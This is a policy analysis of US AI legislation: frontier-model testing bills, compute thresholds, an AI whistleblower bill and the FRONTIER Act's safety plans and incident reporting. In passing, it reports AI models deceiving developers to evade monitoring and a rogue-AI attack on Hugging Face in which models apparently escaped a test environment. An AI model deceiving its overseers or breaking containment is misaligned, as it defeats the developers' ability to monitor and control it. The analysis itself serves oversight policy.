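Five senators had introduced a different testing bill nine months earlier, on December 19, 2024. The sponsors of the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and Angus King, a Maine independent. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

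| | 2024 bill | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | New office in the Commerce Department | New program in the Energy Department |
| Training threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Other conditions | General-purpose, or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work; available to US users | Intended for commercial use |
| Risks tested | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure and social harms |
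| Who runs the tests | The developer, using an evaluation the government designs | The government, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Power to block a model that tests badly | Yes | No |
| Fine | At most $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years for knowingly releasing a blocked model | None |
| Money | $50 million | None |

Under the 2024 bill, the new office would first have estimated how well a person could create, say, a chemical weapon without a frontier model. Developers would then have tested whether their model made this easier and sent in the results. The office could review the results for up to 90 days and prohibit the model's release if the developer had not reduced its risks enough. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. The attorney general could go to court to enforce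 the law, a power that S. 2938 does not explicitly grant.

Romney and the other sponsors also wanted the government to know who had enough computing power to train such models. They would have required owners of very large data centers to report them, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers. The reporting rule would have covered data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A facility running at that speed would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days.

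But the 2024 bill prohibited the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Loss of control could come up only in a study of "unforeseen challenges" every two years. If a model gave a novice usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the office could have blocked the model, while under S. 2938 the Energy Department could only report the problem. S. 2938 would cover a model that deceived its developers about its goals, but the 2024 bill would have covered it only if the deception also made it easier to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

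Hawley and Blumenthal took loss of control much more seriously than Romney's group had, and the minimum fine in their bill, S. 2938, equals the maximum in the earlier one. But S. 2938 gives the government less power to act on what it finds. Hawley and Blumenthal may have thought that Congress should see test results before deciding on a permanent system. The bill's purposes section supports this reading, since it presents the program as a way to give Congress evidence for later decisions.

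Members have also proposed narrower bills about AI and biological weapons. In July 2023 Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have had health officials assess whether AI could help people develop chemical weapons, biological weapons or new pathogens. The bill put no duties on AI developers, which made it easier to support but left officials without the access to unreleased models that a good assessment might need. It expired with the previous Congress.

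Biden's order had set a lower threshold for biological models, but neither of the broader testing bills would cover a small model built specifically for biology. The bill from Romney's group covered models designed for biology only if they also passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had no separate rule for them. A biological design tool trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have exceeded Biden's threshold tenfold but reached only one-hundredth of the threshold in either bill.

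### Whom the compute threshold would catch

S. 2938 imposes duties from the beginning of training, so companies need to be able to check in advance whether it applies to them. A compute threshold allows this because a company knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, but doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do until afterward. The threshold also spares universities and small companies from having to test every model they build to learn whether the law applies to them.

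The amount of computation used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. The research group Epoch AI has described how better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. When the bill came out, Biometric Update noted that some dangerous systems might fall below its computation threshold.

In December 2026 there was strong evidence that this had already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and many had used considerably less. Some of the models below that figure set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). As backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's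 Shortform*, the figure already included the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, so counting that training would not bring these models over the threshold.

Kaplan did not list which models were above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. He thought Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were probably below the threshold and Opus 5.0 possibly was. If he is right, S. 2938 would still make Anthropic a covered developer, because it trained at least a few models above the threshold. The company would have to submit those models for testing but could release most of its other 2026 models without doing so.

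This gap is serious, but it does not make the program useless, at least for now. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, the Energy Department would still see them early. Smaller models with the same abilities might follow only months later, and by then the department would know what to look for. But it would have no authority to test those smaller models, and a rival developer that never trained a model large enough to be covered would be outside the program.

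The gap is also likely to grow. Nesov gave an example in which training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is the threshold. With even a slight further improvement, the law would no longer cover a new model of the same capability.

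Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a model exceeded the threshold. S. 2938 does not require companies to report how much computation they use, so the department would depend on companies to come forward or on outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about three times the threshold, and he lowered his estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high.

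Hawley and Blumenthal did expect the threshold to need changing, so they let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers. But the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it through a joint resolution that became law. Since the bill provides no faster procedure, the resolution would face the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate as an ordinary bill. Romney's group similarly asked the commerce secretary to recommend changes every two years but left it to Congress to enact them. Both approaches seem far too slow if training becomes several times more efficient in a single year.

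Other triggers also have problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Lower loss usually means a stronger model, but later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic ran its evaluations in different configurations.

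Kaplan preferred to look at what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems they do. He also wanted independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal processes. Anthropic has an interest in how Congress regulates it, but the data support his argument that no single number is enough. For a mandatory testing law, though, his approach is partly circular, because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires the test. Congress could avoid this by requiring a brief screening of models above a fairly low compute threshold, and full tests only for those that do well on it, but neither bill does so.

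A threshold based on harm can also miss incidents. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack would fit S. 2938's broad definition of loss of control, but the bill uses that definition only to decide what the government tests for and does not require companies to report incidents when they happen. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, had warned that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough," and that the government also needs reports of later problems.

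### Blackburn's version

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had not sponsored S. 2938, included the testing program in a December 2025 summary of a much larger AI bill and kept it in the draft she released on March 18, 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the same elements as S. 2938: an Energy Department program, mandatory participation, a duty to provide information on request, and a ban on release until the developer complies.

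Blackburn was working with the White House on the draft while running for governor, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). So she was presenting mandatory testing as something a Trump ally could support. But two days later the White House released its own framework and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which is hard to reconcile with a ban on releasing untested models.

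Senator Blackburn's draft is weaker evidence of interest in catastrophic risk than a separate testing bill would be, because it covers much more than testing. The draft is nearly 300 pages long. It would also end Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post, and declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use. People could support it for the sake of child safety or songwriters' royalties without thinking about loss of control. At least one backer did care about the testing. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by her office, quotes a supporter who praised her for recognizing an "urgent need" to strengthen the department's ability to test the most advanced systems.

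### Should the Energy Department do it?

The most detailed criticism of the program came in response to Blackburn's draft. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, agreed that the government should be able to evaluate frontier models but wanted CAISI to do so through voluntary testing. Most of FAI's objections apply equally to S. 2938.

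FAI pointed out that the department would have to build the program in 90 days without additional money. S. 2938 sets the same deadline and also provides no funding. Romney's group, by contrast, allowed 180 days to set up an office and a year to design the evaluation. Because S. 2938 has no separate effective date, its duties would apply immediately, and a company might have to participate in a program that did not exist yet. Blackburn's general 180-day delay before her act takes effect would probably solve this problem.

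The department is a plausible choice because it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and oversees the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Its experts can judge, in a classified setting, whether a model's answer about a warhead is dangerously accurate. FAI replied that CAISI already has relationships with both the AI companies and those laboratories. Blackburn would also have written CAISI into law, and FAI saw no reason to have two federal evaluators. It might make sense for the Energy Department to handle classified weapons questions and CAISI the rest, but neither Blackburn's summary nor S. 2938 sets out any division of labor.

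Security is a harder problem. A frontier model's weights may represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive, and a foreign government that stole them could run the model without its safeguards. FAI counted 159 successful cyber intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. It also noted that Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and that foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons in July 2025. These incidents are a good reason to be careful about sending the department copies of weights, though they do not show that its most secure classified systems are equally vulnerable.

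S. 2938 requires a company to hand over a model's weights before release only if the department asks for them and needs them for the program, although FAI described the handover as a precondition for release. Officials could instead test a model on the company's own computers or through a secure connection. CAISI had already completed dozens of evaluations without any legal power to demand weights. But the bill does not require the department to try such methods first, set a security standard for weights in the department's possession, or specifically protect trade secrets. A general federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

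Delay also worries people, particularly those who see AI as a race with China. Axios noted that when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hold back American companies. A company that lost two months to testing might see a competitor release an equally good model first. S. 2938 requires less delay than the 2024 bill because no one has to approve the results, but its open-ended requests for information make the wait hard to predict.

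The sponsors have not answered most of these criticisms in detail, but they generally reply that companies should not be responsible for judging their own products. Blumenthal accused AI companies of having "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, saying that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

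This does not address FAI's preferred alternative, in which CAISI does the testing and companies take part voluntarily. The best argument against that alternative is that the company with the most worrying model may have the strongest reason to decline. Congress could amend the bill to answer the complaints about money, deadlines and stolen weights, but the disagreement over whether a company should be able to refuse testing would remain. FAI considered CAISI's voluntary approach a "healthy equilibrium", and the sponsors wanted to replace it with a legal duty.

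## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Government testers can study only the models a company shows them. The engineers who build a model usually see its failures first. If managers hide a bad test result, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government, and American law gives that employee little protection.

Congress has protected whistleblowers through separate laws for separate industries rather than one general law, and most protections for private-sector workers depend on the employer having broken a law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) described a scenario that existing law would probably miss. A company trains a model that, with a bit of jailbreaking, can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, managers add safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, misrepresent the test results in public and release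 the model. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee fired for reporting it confidentially to a federal agency might have no legal remedy.

Federal employees have stronger protection, because they may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 also protects some AI workers, but only when they report catastrophic dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

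### What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing company equity they had already earned.

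Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote of the threat, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox days later suggested he had known, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

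Kokotajlo, who later testified at Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, had refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million in equity at risk. OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms after the press coverage.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They warned of risks including loss of control of AI, which could lead to human extinction. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because many of these risks "are not yet regulated." They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels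 had failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

The dispute reached Congress through a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July, one or more anonymous whistleblowers told the SEC in a letter that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade, obtained a copy.

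In a letter to Altman on August 1, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, whether OpenAI had granted those requests, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), both Massachusetts Democrats, also sent Altman questions about whistleblower protections. OpenAI said publicly that it had removed the non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns with government agencies (Press Herald, 2024).

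### What S. 1792 protects

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. His cosponsors were Republicans Blackburn and Hawley and Democrats Schatz, Chris Coons of Delaware and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the same provisions in the House that day as H.R. 3460 (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

Obernolte also helped lead the push for the moratorium on state AI laws, as Bullock and Arnold pointed out. He could consistently support both the moratorium and S. 1792 because the bill doesn't require AI companies to test anything or delay any product. This makes it easier for a Republican to support than S. 2938, but also weaker evidence that its sponsors want binding safety rules. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published by Senator Coons's office,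 Coons said the public needed to learn when AI posed "a substantial danger to public safety." Grassley talked about transparency and accountability. Neither mentioned weapons or loss of control.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report an "AI security vulnerability," a lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. For example, an engineer could report that one stolen password would give access to the server holding a frontier model's weights.

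Workers could also report an "AI violation," which means either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The worker's belief that a violation occurred must be reasonable, even if it turns out to be mistaken. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover warnings about a small biological design tool that neither testing bill applies to.

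The bill protects reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the problem. Outside the company, it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress. It does not protect going to the press, a watchdog group or the public, so it would not have covered signing the 2024 open letter. It is unclear whether the bill protects reports to CAISI, which has the expertise to understand a dangerous test result but isn't a regulator.

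An employer could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for a protected report. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not require a worker to go through private arbitration before seeking help from the Labor Department or a court.

### An engineer's case

Suppose an engineer named Ruth tests models at an AI company. On March 2 she finds that a new model can guide a beginner through disabling a city's water treatment controls. She tells her supervisor, and the company adds a filter, but she gets past it in an hour. Managers schedule the release anyway. On March 20 she reports the danger and the weak filter to a Senate committee, and her supervisor finds out. On April 10 the company fires her and calls it a restructuring.

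Before she can go to court, Ruth has to complain to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation. S. 1792 adopts the procedure for this complaint, including the deadline, from a 2000 aviation safety law. That law, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, gives a worker 90 days from the retaliation to file, so Ruth has until July 9.

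Supporters' descriptions of the bill could lead a worker to miss the deadline for filing the initial complaint. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives a time limit of at least three years for filing a claim. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) lists limits of three, six and ten years. Those limits are in the bill, but they apply only to the later lawsuit. A worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer would probably lose the right to complain, and therefore the right to sue. Congress could easily fix this by extending the complaint deadline. The law protecting railroad workers uses the same aviation procedure but allows 180 days, according to OSHA's rules.

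Ruth files on May 1. To get an investigation, she needs some initial evidence that her report contributed to her firing, which she can provide in her complaint and an interview (OSHA, 2015). She would probably get the investigation, because her supervisor knew about the report and the company fired her three weeks later.

To win, Ruth must prove that her report was a contributing factor in her firing, even if it wasn't the main one. The company can defeat her claim by showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A February layoff list with her name on it might be enough, but a complaint about her attitude that nobody wrote down until April probably would not be.

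Sayidali and colleagues describe a January 2026 case in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the standards in S. 1792, if she could show that a protected report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to present strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

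OSHA has until June 30, 60 days after Ruth filed her complaint, to decide whether it has merit. If OSHA finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order that includes reinstatement, which takes effect even if the company objects. Either side has 30 days to request a hearing, and the labor secretary has 120 days after the hearing to issue a final order. These periods total 210 days, not counting the hearing, so few contested cases would finish within 180 days. If Ruth has no final decision by then, on October 28, and hasn't delayed the case in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

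A whistleblower who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If her salary was $280,000 and she was out of work for a year, the double back pay would come to $560,000 before interest.

### How nuclear workers' protection differs

Nuclear workers have a similar law, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act*. It uses the same burdens of proof and gives workers 180 days to complain, but they must wait a year before going to court, and they receive only ordinary back pay. Unlike S. 1792, it also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal practices and requires employers to post its terms in the workplace.

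The nuclear whistleblower law protects workers who tell their employer about an alleged violation of federal nuclear law. This works fairly well in an industry with detailed safety rules, because a dangerous practice usually breaks one of them. AI developers face few such rules, so a law that protected only reports of violations would leave out many of the risks described in the open letter.

A nuclear worker can also warn the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can order one to shut down. The commission must not wait for a pending retaliation case to end before acting on a substantial safety hazard. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA investigates the alleged safety violation and OSHA investigates the retaliation. No federal agency is responsible for investigating safety warnings about frontier AI. S. 1792 might get Ruth her job back, but it would not require anyone to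 examine the model that could disable the water system.

### Does the bill protect too little?

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Two months later Sayidali and colleagues called S. 1792 the strongest proposal available, but argued that it did not address important ways AI companies keep insiders quiet.

S. 1792 would make nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but would not punish a company for writing one. An employee who doesn't know that the agreement is unenforceable, or can't afford to find out in court, may never report anything. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this problem in finance by prohibiting agreements that impede people from contacting the commission, even if the agreements don't actually stop anyone. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the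 rule, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

The text of S. 1792 supports this criticism, and so does the affair that led to the bill. OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he would not sign an agreement, and S. 1792 does not protect refusing to sign. If he had signed, the bill would have let him report dangers to Congress, but it would not have restored his freedom to criticize OpenAI in public. The bill also lacks the aviation law's protection for workers who are about to report something. If Ruth's company learned of her appointment with the committee and fired her the day before, it could argue that she had not yet reported anything to Congress. She would then have to rely on her earlier warning to her supervisor.

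Sayidali and colleagues also objected that S. 1792 leaves out unpaid red-teamers and academics who test models. They are right, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work. But the bill already covers independent contractors, so they seem mistaken in suggesting that the defense amendment improves on it by adding contractors.

It is less clear whether S. 1792 protects paid staff at outside evaluation groups from retaliation by the AI company whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues think it does not, because a different organization employs the testers, but this may be too pessimistic. The bill forbids an employer to retaliate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual," and does not expressly require that person to be on the same employer's payroll. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court read a corporate fraud law to protect employees of a public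 company's contractors. So if an AI company pressed an evaluation group to fire a tester, the tester would have an argument. It would be much harder to argue that cutting off the tester's access to a model changed the terms of their employment.

It is also unclear whether back pay would include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which Anthropic's engineers have median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a year would roughly equal one year's total pay. The worker might recover most of the lost income, but the company would pay little or nothing extra for retaliating. Gitau and colleagues expect that workers could recover vested equity under the current text, but they describe the law on unvested equity as unsettled. Adding a sentence on equity to the bill would resolve the uncertainty.

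Gitau and colleagues also want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond." They worry that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could point to some cosmetic measure as its response. This overstates the burden, because the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes the response was inadequate. Ruth would have a good case because she got past the filter in an hour. But the wording fits her first warning badly, because on March 2 nobody else at the company knew about the danger, so the company had not yet failed to respond to it. A company could argue that the bill doesn't cover such early warnings, which a safety-minded employer should want.

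They also recommend letting workers keep their jobs while a case is pending. The aviation procedure that the bill borrows already provides for preliminary reinstatement, but its clauses on court enforcement refer to final orders. A company that refused to take Ruth back might therefore argue that a court could not force it to. Quick reinstatement would matter even more to an engineer on a work visa, who might have to leave the country long before winning. S. 1792 has no provision on immigration status.

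The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so Gitau and colleagues warn that it could leave employees who report breaches of SB 53 unprotected. Some of those employees could still use the danger clause, but one who reported only that the company filed a required safety document late probably could not.

### Employers' interests

Bullock and Arnold found no substantial AI industry pushback against S. 1792 by June 2025. They took seriously the worry that a broad law could let a disgruntled employee steal technical secrets and pass them to a competitor. But they noted that the bill would protect only internal reports and reports to government, and would probably not cover fears about highly speculative future harms. It would also protect only "lawful" acts, so an employee who copied a model's weights when leaving could not count on its protection.

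Employers could reasonably object that the bill is too broad. It defines an AI violation to include any violation of federal law "committed during" the development or use of AI, and it defines AI to include systems that improve when given more data. A programmer who reported unpaid overtime while building a bank's fraud detector might therefore qualify for double back pay. The sponsors could narrow this clause without weakening protection for people who report serious dangers.

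Companies might also worry about groundless complaints, since under the aviation procedure a worker who files one pays at most $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees. Reinstatement could also put an engineer whom managers no longer trust back in a job with access to valuable secrets.

Supporters reply that these terms are standard. An article in the National Law Review recommends following whistleblower laws that Congress passed unanimously or without controversy, and cites the Taxpayer First Act as the most recent private-sector example. This is a good defense of jury trials and reinstatement, but it does not address the complaint about overtime cases.

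Bullock and Arnold argue that the burden would be small in any case, because a company can comply by not retaliating. They expect insiders to be an important source of information even if the government later gets stronger powers to inspect AI companies. They cite the SEC, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers in an industry that is already heavily regulated. The comparison is limited because the SEC offers rewards and S. 1792 does not. At best, Ruth could recover what she had lost and some additional money, after months without a salary. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen.

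## The 2026 bills on safety plans, audits and shutdown

In the summer of 2026, House members of both parties wrote bills that would regulate how AI companies manage dangerous models, rather than only test the models or protect employees who report them. One bill would require AI companies to publish safety plans and let outsiders check them. Another would require companies to be able to shut a model down in an emergency.

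### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had questioned Altman about whistleblowers, released a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) took subjects from other bipartisan bills, including whistleblowers, fraud, data center energy use and writing CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

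The draft would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 2025 moratorium, which Obernolte helped lead, included no such federal duties. Accepting these duties is better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than sponsoring the whistleblower bill, though the draft also gave Obernolte the limits on state laws he wanted.

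The preemption went well beyond catastrophic risk. A document from Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to loss of control, but thought the draft fell short and that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good.

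The sponsors responded by rewriting the draft. On July 23 they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and dropped most of the rest. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, backed the draft and then cosponsored the bill. Peters said in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, that he had supported the draft "so we could develop a better bill."

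Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. It changed its position because the sponsors had narrowed the preemption to catastrophic risk.

### Which risks and which companies

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of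 its developer or user.

This is narrower than the list of harms in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, which included damage to labor markets and civil liberties. Falling share prices don't count as property damage either. If a rogue agent destroyed $200 million of equipment and the victim's market value fell by $5 billion, the incident would be well below the threshold.

Like both of the broad testing bills, the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that figure. This is a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so covering those models would require a new act of Congress.

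Every company that trains a frontier model would have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit. The strictest rules would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Anthropic's revenue is far above $5 billion.

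These tests leave out a well-funded company with no revenue. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the June draft, cited Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded, as an example. The sponsors lowered the revenue threshold in July but kept it, so a lab that spent $20 billion on research before its first sale would still not need a safety plan.

### Who judges the safety plan

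In its plan, a large developer would have to set risk thresholds and explain how it checks whether a model has crossed them. It would also have to explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights from theft, and responds to incidents. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days. The company would have to publish its plan and follow it.

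Suppose a company's plan allows it to release a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, as long as a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. The yearly auditor would check whether the filter meets that threshold. If it does, the company passes, even if 95% is far too low.

For the largest developers, the sponsors therefore added an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and the company's actions under it reduce the risk enough. Its staff could see unredacted records, question employees and examine systems. They would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften a report before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the answer.

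The verifiers would apply an odd standard for a law about catastrophes. Risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths. If the verifier valued each life at $10 million, roughly as federal agencies do, the risk would come to $1 billion, and a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass easily. The bill doesn't require this exact calculation. A verifier could give extra weight to very large losses, but the definition doesn't require that either.

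In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would be the ones weighing costs against benefits. This is only partly right, because a verifier would review the largest companies' judgment, though the companies would still make the decision. The bill clearly punishes a company that refuses to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but does not clearly punish one that answers by rejecting the report. The department might be able to close this gap by regulation.

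King, a research fellow at FAI, defended the approach, arguing that licensed verifiers can keep up with changing technology while technical standards written into a statute cannot. This is a good argument if competent verifiers exist and stay independent. But the company would choose its own verifier, which could tempt it to pick a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

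### Reporting an escape and preventing one

A frontier developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident," down from 15 days in the June draft. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

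Unlike SB 53, these rules would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, if the models involved were above the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum damage for a loss of control to be reportable, and it doesn't exempt one that begins during a test. But it doesn't define loss of control, so companies and officials could disagree about whether less dramatic cases count.

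OpenAI disclosed the attack only days before the sponsors introduced their bill, and the bill does little to prevent another one. It would require companies to protect weights from theft, but not specifically to keep a model from breaking out of its test environment. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Subramanyam proposed adding language on containment and pressed for a markup in September. A containment rule would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than a reporting deadline, which applies only after a model has escaped.

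### Who can shut a model down

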